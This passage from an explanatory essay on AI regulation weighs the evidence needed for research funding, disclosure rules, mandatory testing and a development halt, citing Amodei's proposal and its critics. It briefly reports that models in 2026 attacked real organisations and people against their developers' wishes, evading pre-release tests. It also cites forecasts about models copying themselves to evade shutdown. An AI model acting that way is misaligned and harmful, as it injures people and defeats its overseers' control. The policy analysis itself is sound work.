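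The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit.

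Amodei's interests don't settle whether the plan is good. A company might support strict rules because it believes in the danger, because the rules would hurt its rivals, or both. Looking at which companies each rule would burden is more useful. The waiting period would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. Outside testing could favour large companies if small ones had to pay for the same tests, but this advantage would be much smaller if the law covered only the most capable models.

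### Different measures need different evidence

The question of whether there is enough evidence to "regulate AI" is too vague, because the proposed measures differ so much in what people would give up. The table lists, for each of four measures, what its supporters should have to show.

| Measure | What people give up if the danger isn't real | What its supporters should show |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding for safety research | Some money and researchers' time | A plausible route to catastrophe, and research that might block it |
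| Disclosure and incident reports | Paperwork and some trade secrets | Companies have important safety information that outsiders lack |
| Mandatory testing before release | Delays and higher costs, especially for small companies | Some models may be dangerous, and tests can detect at least some of them |
| A halt to development | Possibly years of benefits, and a lead over less careful rivals | The next systems pose a serious risk, lesser measures won't control it, and rivals won't simply carry on |

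Even the sceptics' estimates are enough to justify research funding, but larger requests need better evidence that the extra research would help. Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, at a time when only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. That would take far more from other work than a modest grant programme would.

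People can support disclosure without agreeing on how likely catastrophe is. If a company answers "you haven't shown that our model is dangerous" but holds the information needed to show it, that answer is a reason for disclosure.

Mandatory testing needs more support, and the incidents of 2026 provide a good deal of it. Models attacked real organisations and people against their developers' wishes, and Anthropic's own tests before release had missed the problem. That record makes it hard to argue that companies should decide alone which tests to run. But because tests can miss such problems, a law requiring only a standard set of them might give the public false confidence.

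Supporters of a general halt carry the heaviest burden of proof. The evidence so far doesn't show that the next generation of models will probably cause a catastrophe, but a much lower probability could justify a halt. Supporters still have to defend their estimate and explain how the halt would work in countries that don't want it. Someone who puts the risk at 20% may think they have already met this burden, but they can't expect a sceptic who puts it at 0.12% to agree on the present evidence.

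A conditional halt is easier to justify. Bengio and colleagues want companies to make "if-then" commitments, which specify what they will do if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability, and want governments to be ready to stop development until protections are adequate. The Forecasting Research Institute's median sceptic, for instance, saw only a 1% chance that evaluators would find by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves and evade shutdown. A sceptic who believes that estimate should think a halt tied to that finding very unlikely, and so expect to lose very little by agreeing to it. If evaluators did find this, the burden of proof would move to the developer, who would have to show that it was safe to continue.
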